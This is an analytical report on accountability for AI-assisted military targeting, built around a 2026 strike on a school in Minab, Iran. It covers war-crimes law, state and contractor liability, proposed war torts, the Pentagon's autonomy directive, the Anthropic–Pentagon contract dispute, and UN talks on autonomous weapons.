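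The reply doesn't cover every case. Suppose good tests show that a weapon hits a wrong target once in 10,000 attacks, and a commander uses it in an empty desert, where it kills a shepherd. Nobody seems to have done anything wrong. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept this conclusion in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) and compare the weapon to a bridge that meets a proper safety standard but collapses in an exceptional flood. Ordinary artillery shells also sometimes kill civilians when nobody is to blame, so if Sparrow's first premise rules out the autonomous weapon, it seems to rule out artillery too.

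The reply also makes the commander responsible for taking a risk, not for the killing itself. If a reckless launch kills 30 people, the law will usually treat the commander more leniently than one who ordered 30 deaths, and the victims' families may feel that nobody has answered for what happened.

The programmer's excuse depends on an accurate warning. A company that reports how often its software recognises tanks, but not how often it mistakes a bus for one, hasn't given a proper warning. Few people dispute that punishing a machine is pointless, but courts regularly order companies to pay damages even though a company, like a machine, can't suffer. Sparrow's list leaves out the organisation that bought the weapon, decided how much testing was enough and set the rules for using it.

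People approved the strikes that used Lavender and Maven, so neither is the kind of weapon Sparrow had in mind. Responsibility for Minab is hard to assign because many people handled a false record, and each may have an excuse. One analyst reportedly noted the change in 2019 but didn't choose the targets, and the staff who chose them didn't see the note. The law can require proof that one person had a guilty mind, or it can hold the state liable without that proof.

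### When an unlawful strike is a crime

Many violations of the law of war are not war crimes, as Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) explains. The case that the Minab strike was a violation is strong. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, published months before the UN investigators reported, argues that officers failed in their duty to take precautions because they could have checked a fixed site against commercial satellite images.

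The article's conclusion about distinction is more tentative. A school is a civilian object whatever the attacker believes, but the United States holds that an attacker needs only a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is lawful. Reviewers may well have believed in good faith that the building was military. Whether that belief was reasonable depends on how much checking they could have done.

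A criminal court must also examine what the accused was thinking. An officer is negligent if he should realise that a record may be wrong but doesn't. He is reckless if he realises there is a substantial risk and attacks anyway without good reason. He acts intentionally if he knows the building is a school and makes it his target.

Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), normally requires intent and knowledge. Just Security's article concludes that a mistake caused by an old database entry falls well short of that standard. But the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled in the Galić case that a "wilful" attack on civilians could include a reckless one. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) also counts serious violations committed recklessly as war crimes, and an analysis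 in Lawfare argues that those responsible for Minab may be guilty if they were reckless enough. *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes* (2021) questions whether customary law, which binds states without a treaty, includes this standard or whether lawyers have repeated the claim until it became familiar.

Targeting software can make a guilty state of mind harder to prove. An officer who sees a building marked as military can sincerely believe that it is, and a sincere mistake of fact is usually a defence to a crime that requires intent. Automation bias makes him a poor safeguard against the software's errors, and it also supports this defence. But the software can also make proof easier. If his screen showed 60 per cent confidence and he approved the strike after 20 seconds, prosecutors would have written evidence that he knew about the risk. This gives an army that wants to protect its officers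 a reason not to display uncertainty.

A failure to take precautions isn't a war crime by itself, but the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* points out that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. The UN investigators' case against the United States relies on this kind of inference.

### The UN mission's reasoning

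The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel of experts that the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022, published its findings on 17 September 2026. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects.

The mission first ruled out a stray missile. Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* quotes the mission's conclusion that the school was "the intended point of impact", partly because more than one missile hit it. An officer can aim at a building without knowing that it is a school, and the quoted passages describe the mental element as recklessness, although Truthout describes the conclusion as a finding of intent to strike a civilian target.

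The mission pointed to murals, signs and a playground that publicly identified the school and that the attackers should have checked, according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. It concluded that the failure to update the database and verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". It wrote that the United States had attacked while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", as quoted in The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*.

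This is the most important step and the hardest to prove. Officers could have discovered the school from its murals and playground, which is evidence of negligence, but recklessness requires evidence that they knew about the risk. Common Dreams' *UN Experts Say US War Crimes Likely in Iran School, Sports Complex* reports that the mission also relied on public statements by President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth, which it said showed that they had given civilian protection and the law a lower priority. Early in the war, for example, Hegseth dismissed "stupid rules of engagement". Such statements are some evidence of the leaders' attitude, but not of what anybody in the targeting process knew about this building.

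The warnings that senior commanders bypassed, according to CNN's sources, may be better evidence. If commanders knew that many entries were badly out of date and approved them without checking, they knew about a risk even if they had never heard of the school. Whether that risk was "substantial" depends partly on whether a court measures it for each target or across all of them. If commanders know that one entry in 500 is wrong and attack 1,000 targets, the risk for any one target is only 0.2 per cent, but the chance that at least one target is wrong is about 86 per cent. A defence lawyer would emphasise the first figure and a prosecutor the second. A court would also have to ask whether commanders had a good reason to take the risk, which is difficult to argue if the strike on the building could have waited.

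The mission attributes this awareness to "the United States", but a criminal court would have to attribute it to a person. The court can't convict an officer by combining what an analyst knew in 2019 with what a general decided in 2026.

The Minab strike is also hard to classify as "indiscriminate." The law forbids attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, and the usual example is shelling a town without aiming at anything in particular. At Minab, the attackers aimed accurately at one building that they had misclassified. One could argue that someone who attacks a building without checking what it is has not directed the attack at a *military* objective, but this makes the crime depend heavily on how careless the checking was. This argument would also be difficult to take to the ICC, because the Rome Statute has no separate crime of indiscriminate attack. Its closest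 provision concerns attackers who know they will cause clearly excessive civilian harm.

The mission said the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Other news accounts of the findings don't mention this, and it doesn't fit easily with reports that staff selected the building from an old list. If this is true, the attackers had a specific military target in mind, which weakens the case for calling the strike indiscriminate. Investigators would then need to ask how recent the intelligence was and how many civilians the attackers expected to kill along with the commander.

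The mission's argument about its other case was simpler. That strike, on the same day, hit a sports complex in Lamerd and killed 22 civilians by the mission's count. The mission blamed American Precision Strike Missiles, which scatter tungsten pellets over a wide area, and said attackers couldn't limit the missiles' effects as the law requires. That conclusion doesn't depend on what anyone believed about the building. Centcom denies carrying out the strike.

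Some lawyers who criticized the war still found the mission's reasoning inadequate. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) calls the attack on Iran an act of aggression and says the United States undoubtedly committed war crimes during the conflict, but rejects the mission's war-crimes analysis as unconvincing. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, writes that the mission "could have said more to make a convincing case".

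### The American response and what can follow

The White House dismissed the findings and said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave them no credibility and noted that the administration had withdrawn from the Human Rights Council, according to Gulf News' *Report finds US attacks on Iranian school, sports complex may be war*. The Pentagon said its own investigation was continuing. None of these responses addressed the evidence. Trump had said in June that "nobody" attacked the school on purpose, but that doesn't rebut an accusation of recklessness.

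The mission can't charge anyone, and its report doesn't bind any government. Its standard of "reasonable grounds to believe" is also much lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal conviction requires. Prosecutors can still use its evidence, which includes satellite images, videos and interviews with 73 people about events in Iran.

The ICC currently has no clear way to take the case. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the court, and the United States could veto a referral by the Security Council. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction by declaration, but prosecutors could then investigate Iranian officials too. The same UN report accuses Iran's authorities of crimes against humanity, so they have a strong reason not to accept. Some countries' courts can try foreigners for war crimes committed abroad, but they would need evidence against a particular person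 and, in most cases, custody of that person.

An American court-martial is more realistic. Just Security's article recommends a charge of dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the US military code. Prosecutors would have to prove that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and wilfully or negligently failed to carry it out. They wouldn't need to prove that anyone meant to hit a school. But the charge applies only to people in uniform, so it wouldn't cover a civilian analyst or software engineer, and it is much less serious than a war crime.

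Earlier cases give little reason to expect prosecutions. After American aircraft killed at least 42 people at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges. It punished nobody for the 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

### Commanders and the crimes of others

Commanders can also be guilty of crimes committed by people under their control. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, prosecutors must prove that a military commander had effective control over the people who committed the crime, knew or should have known about it, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it or have it punished. Just Security's article says the commander must have known or consciously disregarded clear information, but that is the Statute's test for civilian superiors, such as ministers, and it is harder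 for prosecutors to meet than the test for military commanders.

Even under the lower standard, the main obstacle to convicting a commander is that a subordinate must first have committed a crime. An autonomous weapon can't commit crimes, so its commander can't be guilty of failing to prevent them. The same problem arises when people make the mistake. If everyone who handled the Minab target was merely negligent, there was no war crime for their commander to prevent, however badly he supervised them.

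Prosecutors could instead charge a commander for his own decision to approve the strike, and might argue that he knew the list was unreliable and removed the checks anyway. The Lawfare analysis urged the military's investigators to consider whether Hegseth's cuts to the civilian harm teams had played a part. Hegseth is a civilian and therefore outside the court-martial system, and a decision to reduce staff months before a strike falls far short of showing that he knew about a particular target.

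### What the state owes

A state is responsible when its conduct breaks an international obligation, even if investigators haven't identified the officer at fault. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, which the United States has joined, makes a state responsible for everything its armed forces do and requires it to pay compensation for certain violations where the case calls for it. If the US Navy fired the missiles, the United States is responsible for the strike whether a person or a program chose the target.

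Software can make it harder to prove that the state broke a rule. The duty of precaution requires what is "feasible", so a claimant has to show that officers could have checked more carefully in the time they had. A government can reply that the software had already checked the data, and outsiders may not know what the software did. At Minab this defence would be weak, because there was public evidence of a school.

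Human Rights Watch says that a state that breaks the law of war must make full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation. The UN mission also called for full compensation for the victims, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). In practice, it is hard to find a court that can order this. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states consent, and the United States has ended the 1955 treaty that Iran used to bring several earlier cases. The court also ruled in 2012, in a case between Germany and Italy, that one country's courts generally can't hear claims against another country over its armed forces' wartime acts.

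The *Vincennes* case shows that a payment is still possible. Iran sued the United States over the airliner in 1989. The two settled in 1996, eight years after the shootdown, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians who had died, without admitting legal liability. Iran would struggle to bring the same lawsuit now.

### Suing the contractor

Victims might instead sue the company that made the software. American law protects military suppliers in several ways. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine who drowned in a crashed helicopter sued its maker because the escape hatch opened outwards and water pressure held it shut. The Supreme Court ruled that a supplier isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any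 dangers it knew about and the government didn't.

Families of passengers on the Iranian airliner sued the United States and companies that had helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case because Congress has not allowed claims arising from combat. The court applied this rule to people the military had attacked by mistake. Judges have since disagreed about how far the protection extends to contractors.

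Software doesn't fit the *Boyle* test neatly. The government can approve a drawing of a hatch, but for a learning system it may specify only the required performance and leave the design to the company. That might weaken the company's claim that the government approved the design. In a case about Minab, lawyers would probably argue over whether Maven should have warned staff about old data. Palantir already denies responsibility for the data. The feature it added after the strike might not help the families much, because American courts generally don't accept a later repair as proof that the original product was defective.

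These protections reduce a company's incentive to prevent harm to foreign civilians. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, writes that the losses from defective products fall on taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians instead. Contractors still want their equipment to work because they hope to win more contracts, but they also have reasons to exaggerate what it can do. The *Boyle* rule at least encourages them to disclose known dangers. Crootof argues that the Pentagon discouraged such disclosure when it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

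### War torts

Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, thinks there is a gap in the law on wartime accidents. She agrees that courts shouldn't convict people who didn't act wilfully, and that states aren't responsible under existing law if they haven't broken a rule. But the victims of an accident then have no right to compensation, and the armed force has less reason to prevent another.

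Crootof's solution is a "war tort". A tort is a civil wrong that leads to compensation rather than punishment, and some torts don't require fault. For example, a company that uses dynamite may have to pay for a neighbour's broken windows even if it was careful. She first proposed war torts in 2016 for autonomous weapons that cause serious violations without any person intending them. In 2022 she broadened the idea to require states to pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts in war.

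Under the broader version, the families at Minab would have to prove only that an American strike killed their relatives. They wouldn't need to know who had updated the database, what Maven recommended or whether anyone was reckless. This is a great advantage when the government holds all the records. The broader version would also compensate for the death of the shepherd in the desert, which was nobody's fault.

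The effect on military behaviour is less certain. The *Vincennes* settlement averaged about $250,000 per victim. At that rate, without adjusting for inflation, compensation for the 156 deaths in the Minab prosecutor's count would cost about $39 million, very little for the Pentagon. Compensation would probably deter careless strikes only if it were much higher, or if the unit responsible had to pay from its own budget and explain why. Crootof acknowledges that such schemes wouldn't eliminate accidents or prevent war crimes.

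There are also objections of principle. A country defending itself against an invasion would have to pay for civilians killed in lawful attacks on the invader, even if the invader had hidden among them. A rich country might pay the compensation and carry on as before. States would have to agree to the system, and those that carry out the most air strikes have the least reason to agree. Crootof herself says that calling for more accountability now "feels like shouting into the wind". Some of these objections are weaker against her 2016 proposal, which covered only serious violations, but victims would then have to prove a violation.

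War torts also address only part of Sparrow's argument. They ensure that somebody pays, but he asked who deserves blame, and liability without fault is designed to leave that question open.

### The records an investigator would need

Every route except a no-fault payment depends on what people knew and checked. For a strike like Minab, the most useful records would be these:

| Record | What it could establish | Likely holder |
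|---|---|---|
| Edit history of the target's database entry | Who classified the building, and who reviewed it later | Defense Intelligence Agency, Centcom |
| Images and notes that reviewers opened | Whether they had signs of a school in front of them | Defense Intelligence Agency, Centcom |
| Software version and settings | Whether the system could detect old data | Pentagon, Palantir |
| The recommendation as it appeared on screen | What the officer saw, including any warning | Centcom, possibly Palantir |
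| Name and time for each approval | Who authorised the strike and how long the review took | Centcom |
| Launch orders and damage assessments | Whether anyone looked again between missiles | Centcom, US Navy |

Launch orders matter because the missiles hit the school one after another. Just Security's article asks whether anyone reassessed the target after the first hit, or whether the military had programmed all the missiles in advance. Approval times are also useful. A 20-second approval is good evidence that the officer checked very little at that point, but an hour-long one may only mean that he left the file open.

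The military would also have to preserve the software as it was on the day of the strike, because an updated version might flag an entry that the old one accepted. If a language model wrote part of the recommendation, the military would have to keep the original output too, because the same version might give a different answer when an investigator ran it again.

Almost all of these records belong to the government under investigation or its contractor. Customary law and American military rules both require the United States to investigate credible allegations of war crimes by its own forces, but neither guarantees that outsiders will see the evidence. The UN mission asked the United States for information and meetings in June and received no reply. In an American lawsuit, the government could try to withhold the records as state secrets.

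In a case between states, an international court can partly compensate for one side's control of the evidence. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice allowed a state to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence when its opponent controlled the territory where the evidence would be found. A claimant could argue for the same approach when its opponent controls the database. Criminal courts have less freedom, because an accused officer is entitled to the benefit of the doubt even if his own government created that doubt by withholding the log.

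## Rules and negotiations on human control

Rules on human control apply when an army buys, sets up or launches a weapon, whereas courts deal with a strike afterwards, usually without the records they need. The most detailed rules are national policies, which a government writes for its own forces and can change without anyone else's agreement.

### The Pentagon's directive

The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive lets the Pentagon build weapons that choose their own targets, including people, as long as commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". People sometimes mistake it for a ban on killer robots. The US government explained in a 2018 paper that the appropriate level varies with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even the function within a single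 weapon. The Pentagon needs some flexibility because it has both ship guns and long-range drones. But the directive sets no minimum, so outsiders can hardly ever show that the Pentagon has required too little human judgment.

The approval procedure is more demanding. For weapons that need senior review, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all give approval before formal development starts. Before troops receive the weapon, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition. Testers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that it completes its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't keep to those limits, it must break off the attack or request operator input. If machine learning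 changes how the system operates, testers must repeat the tests.

A drone that searches an area for trucks would normally need this review, but one that follows a truck its pilot has marked would not, because the directive classes it as semi-autonomous. The directive doesn't cover programs that aren't weapons, so the review did not apply to Maven, the software through which the school at Minab became a recommended target.

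The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", which are most likely to arise during a war. Congress has set no limits of its own on autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon must tell it about any change to the directive within 30 days and report every year until 2029 on the weapons it has approved and deployed. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 added a duty to notify Congress of each waiver, though the notice doesn't prevent the weapon from being used.

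The European Union has no equivalent, because its AI Act exempts purely military systems and leaves each member state to make its own rules for its army. If an army lends such a system to the police, the Act applies to the police's use of it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can also set limits by contract. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company drop both restrictions and allow all lawful uses.

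The Pentagon said it had no plans to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. It objected that Congress and the department make the rules for the armed forces, and that a private company should not be able to veto a military operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without a person, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be important for defence. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible.

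The two positions were further apart than they sound. No American statute bans fully autonomous weapons, and Directive 3000.09 allows senior officials to approve them. "All lawful uses" would therefore have included fully autonomous weapons, which Anthropic refused to support, whatever the Pentagon planned at the time.

Anthropic did not give way. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced that he would declare the company a supply-chain risk. That label is normally used to stop foreign adversaries from tampering with equipment, and it also restricts how other military contractors can use Claude. The war with Iran began the next day, while Claude was still part of Maven.

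Anthropic sued in two courts in March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, suspended the measures in the case before her, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation made under the other law while it considered the case. The two rulings left Anthropic free to work with other agencies but shut out of Pentagon contracts.

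OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. The agreement allows all lawful purposes, but bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. That clause adds little to Directive 3000.09, which often doesn't require human control and which the Pentagon can rewrite. OpenAI said it would also rely on technical safeguards that it runs itself. xAI reportedly accepted all lawful uses.

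Hegseth's objection has some merit. Officers can't plan around software whose maker might withdraw it in the middle of an operation, and voters didn't choose Anthropic's executives. But a supplier that knows its product is unreliable has good reason to refuse to sell it for uses that could kill people. Contract limits are weak in practice because each binds only one company. If one laboratory refuses, the Pentagon can turn to another whose models may be no more reliable.

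### Nuclear pledges

At least four of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will stay in control of any use of nuclear weapons. No court or inspector enforces these political statements, and their wording differs. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed more narrowly that people should control the decision itself.

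Suppose one program warns of incoming missiles, a second ranks an immediate strike as the best response, and a president with eight minutes to decide follows that recommendation. A person has made the decision, which is all that the American and Chinese leaders affirmed. The 2022 wording covers more, because judging whether the alarm is real informs the decision. But an officer who merely passes on the software's assessment is also "involved", and the pledge doesn't specify how much the officer must check. A system that detects 99 per cent of attacks can still raise alarms that are nearly always false, so a president could start a nuclear war by mistake without breaking any of these pledges.

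The commitments do exclude a machine that launches by itself, like the one researchers described to British members of parliament. This exclusion is useful even if other governments can't verify it, because a state that built such a machine to frighten an enemy would have to announce it, and so reveal that it had broken its commitment.

The pledges also cover only control of a state's own nuclear weapons, so they would not forbid an attack on another state's nuclear forces by autonomous drones with ordinary explosives. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones hit Russian airbases and damaged bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. A much larger attack of that kind, by autonomous drones, could make a government fear that it was losing its nuclear deterrent.

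### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The only talks that might produce a treaty on autonomous weapons in general take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states. Its group of experts met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. The group's mandate, which the United Nations (2025) reproduces, was to formulate "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The experts could therefore draft much of a treaty's content with states that didn't want one.

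The elements adopted on 4 September 2026 include a description of the weapons, prohibitions drawn from the law of war, and measures on risk and accountability. They also make human judgement and control a requirement for complying with the law. Italy's delegate said people can exercise both "directly or indirectly", according to the United Nations transcript. On a broad reading, an officer who sets a drone's target profile and search area an hour before it attacks has exercised control indirectly.

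According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on cuts to widely supported provisions. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. The CCW GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 gives an idea of what was cut.

| In the December 2025 draft | By September 2026 | Source |
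|---|---|---|
| Human control is needed to comply with all international law | Only the law of war remains | Human Rights Watch |
| States must consider the rules in design and development as well as use | References to design and development removed | Human Rights Watch |
| Commanders must have due regard for ethical considerations | Reference to ethics removed | Human Rights Watch |
| States should review major modifications to existing weapons | Left for later discussion | France and the United States, in the United Nations transcript |
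| A weapon should not significantly change its own mission parameters without a person | Left for later discussion | France, in the United Nations transcript |

References to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were also removed. Losing the review of modified weapons matters more than losing the mention of ethics, which would have been hard to apply. The review is a practical safeguard because, after lawyers have assessed a drone, an army can install new software that changes which targets it recognises. The Pentagon's directive already requires new tests after such changes, so the idea is workable. Removing the references to design and development leaves the duties to whoever uses the weapon, after its makers have determined what its sensors can distinguish.

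States also disagree about what they accepted. Nicole van Rooijen, who runs the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, called the text's affirmation of human control the decisive point, according to Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (2026). In the United Nations transcript, Türkiye states that this wording creates no legal standard beyond existing law and doesn't require "constant direct human control" in every phase of an attack. It adds that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

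The United States praised the paragraphs on human judgement. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* describes consistent US opposition to fixed formulas such as "meaningful human control" and "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Supporters of the word "meaningful" generally mean that an operator must understand the target and the situation well enough to be responsible for the attack, and must be able to stop it. The American phrase "appropriate levels" allows a government to decide that judgement before launch is enough for a particular weapon.

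### The November review conference

Support for negotiations grew quickly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that 42 countries said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 such countries, including 70 members of the convention, about 55 per cent of its membership. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument.

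The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon (more than 95 by Stop Killer Robots' count, according to Anews), and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The 163 votes in New York are a poor measure of support for a treaty, since a state can vote for "an instrument" and still want a non-binding one.

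Ukraine was among the countries that supported or were open to a protocol, LB.ua reports, although it has tested its own fully autonomous weapons. These positions can be consistent, since a country that expects its enemy to use such weapons has reason to develop them and to want limits on both sides.

The convention works by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal that 127 states support. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) describes how Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled during the week. Negotiators argued for hours over a few words and finished after four in the morning on 21 November.

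*Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, in Yeni Şafak, reports that the states settled on the word "develop" in the experts' mandate because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate", as the conference president, Julien Thöni, told reporters. The experts have until the end of 2028 to develop an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, "alongside other possible measures", according to Anews. That year they are also due to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

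This goes further than the old mandate, under which the group could only formulate elements, but not as far as the seven states wanted, because a recommendation in 2028 will also need consensus. If Russia or the United States still objects then, the two years could end with a finished text that is not binding on any state.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the way to a binding treaty was "still open" (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Infocom reports that a diplomat from a country that wants new law was disappointed but thought the result could have been much worse.

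### Why the major powers hold back

In September Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully covers these weapons and that he saw no convincing case for further restrictions. He said the weapons could reduce the harm war does, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Under that approach, Russia itself would judge whether people had enough control over the Zaporizhzhia drone, which had no antenna, when it was sent to a petrol station.

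The American position is less absolute. The US delegate said the experts needed more time on how existing rules apply and when to review modified weapons, and suggested more annual sessions, technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. These requests are sensible for people drafting a detailed text, but they also delay any commitment while the United States continues to develop the weapons.

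Israel makes the Harpy, so it would have a direct interest in any treaty that covered weapons that search for their own targets. China said only that it supports developing rules inside the convention and wants a mandate that everyone accepts, which commits it to very little. India warned against stigmatising new technology or hindering research, and wanted the group to continue its discussions.

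Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the convention without these governments, either through the General Assembly or in a process of their own. After the CCW failed to agree on a ban on anti-personnel mines in 1996, a group of governments wrote one outside it the following year, and most countries joined. The United States, Russia and China did not, and five countries on or near Russia's border have since decided to leave because they fear an invasion. Such a treaty can still make a weapon less acceptable and harder to sell, but one on autonomous weapons would begin without several of the armies most likely to use them. South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, warned in September against moving the talks elsewhere because rival forums could produce competing rules.

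### A ban, limits on use, or existing law

The main campaigners for a treaty want to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others. The ICRC would ban those whose effects users can't predict and those that target people, and restrict the rest. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for one year of negotiations on a similar mix of bans and restrictions.

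A ban on targeting people with autonomous weapons would be easier for soldiers to follow than a rule that depended on judging each situation. It would also avoid relying on sensors to tell a fighter from a civilian or recognise a surrender, which they often can't do. The UN human rights office fears that armed groups and criminals could obtain such weapons unless states prohibit them. A treaty would not bind criminals, but it could reduce the number of factories and stockpiles they might buy or steal from.

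The ban would still permit an autonomous attack on a tank, even if it killed the crew. It would also need careful wording, because a designer could claim that a weapon was targeting rifles rather than the people carrying them. Opponents can argue that a drone that recognises soldiers might do less harm than shelling the village they are in. That depends on how often the drone mistakes villagers for soldiers, and no army has published combat data on this.

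Under the December 2025 draft, states using weapons that a treaty would allow should limit the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon may make by itself. They should also restrict targets to military objects, which on a plain reading excludes people.

Limiting the area and duration of a drone's search can greatly reduce the risk to civilians. Suppose a drone searches for military trucks, and in each square kilometre a civilian truck that matches its target profile appears once every ten hours. If the drone searches 2 square kilometres for half an hour, it will encounter an average of 0.1 matching civilian trucks. If the same drone searches 20 square kilometres for ten hours, it will encounter an average of 20, which is 200 times as many. Limiting the drone to one attack would cap the damage, though that attack might still hit a civilian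 truck.

Armies have reason to resist fixed limits on how long an autonomous weapon may operate, because ten hours might be safe over open sea while half an hour might be reckless beside a market. A treaty could set limits for populated areas and leave the rest to commanders, but the experts have not agreed on any figures.

States that prefer to rely on existing law point out that it already forbids attacks on civilians, whether a person or a machine selects the target. Much of the December draft restates existing law, and a treaty made up of such clauses would change little. For example, the draft prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that can't comply with the law of war, which is already illegal.

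But existing law is a poor guide if lawyers can't agree on what it requires. Sari (2026) and the ICRC, for example, disagree about how much of a user's duty to verify a target can be met before launch. If Sari is right, some missions that armies now consider lawful may not be. An agreed answer would help even governments that don't want stricter rules, because their officers would know before a mission what a court might later ask of them. The case for new law is therefore strongest where it would settle such a dispute or set a practical limit, rather than only repeat the Geneva Conventions.

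### Checking that states comply

Inspectors can count missile silos from satellites, but they can't photograph the software setting that determines whether a drone finds its own targets.

To detect forbidden software in an army's drones, inspectors would need access to the software at unpredictable times. If 5 per cent of 10,000 drones had forbidden software, inspectors who examined 60 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But an army that knew when the inspectors were coming could load permitted software onto all 10,000 beforehand and change it back when they left. Few governments would give a rival the chance to study how their weapons recognise targets, and Türkiye has already put on record that the September text does not require states to share source code or training data.

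Records of actual attacks may be easier to check. An army could log each mission's orders, target profile, area and software version, then deposit a digital fingerprint of the log with an outside body, which would reveal nothing about the mission. If a strike later killed civilians, the army would have to produce a log that matched the fingerprint, so it couldn't invent a new one. This would not catch an army that wrote a false log or never deposited a fingerprint. The September text is also a weak basis for this scheme because it no longer refers to traceability.

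The December draft relied on states to investigate their own incidents and to exchange information voluntarily about legal reviews. Such exchanges can build some trust between governments that want to comply, but they do much less to expose a government that doesn't.

A rule can work without inspectors, and armies have largely kept to the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has none. But they gave up little, because they had other ways to disable an enemy soldier. Autonomous targeting is much more tempting because it lets a drone attack after jamming has cut off its pilot. Each side in a war might also expect the other to cheat on any limits.

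States could respond with rules about things outsiders can see. A treaty might forbid armies to sell small drones with anti-personnel warheads and software that recognises people, because investigators can buy exported weapons and examine captured ones. It might also require a working radio link on drones sent into cities, so that wreckage without an antenna, like that in Zaporizhzhia, would count as evidence of a violation. Investigators could check for an antenna without having to prove what the software had done. However, an army could fit an antenna and not use it, and drones that people guide through a fibre-optic cable would need an exception.
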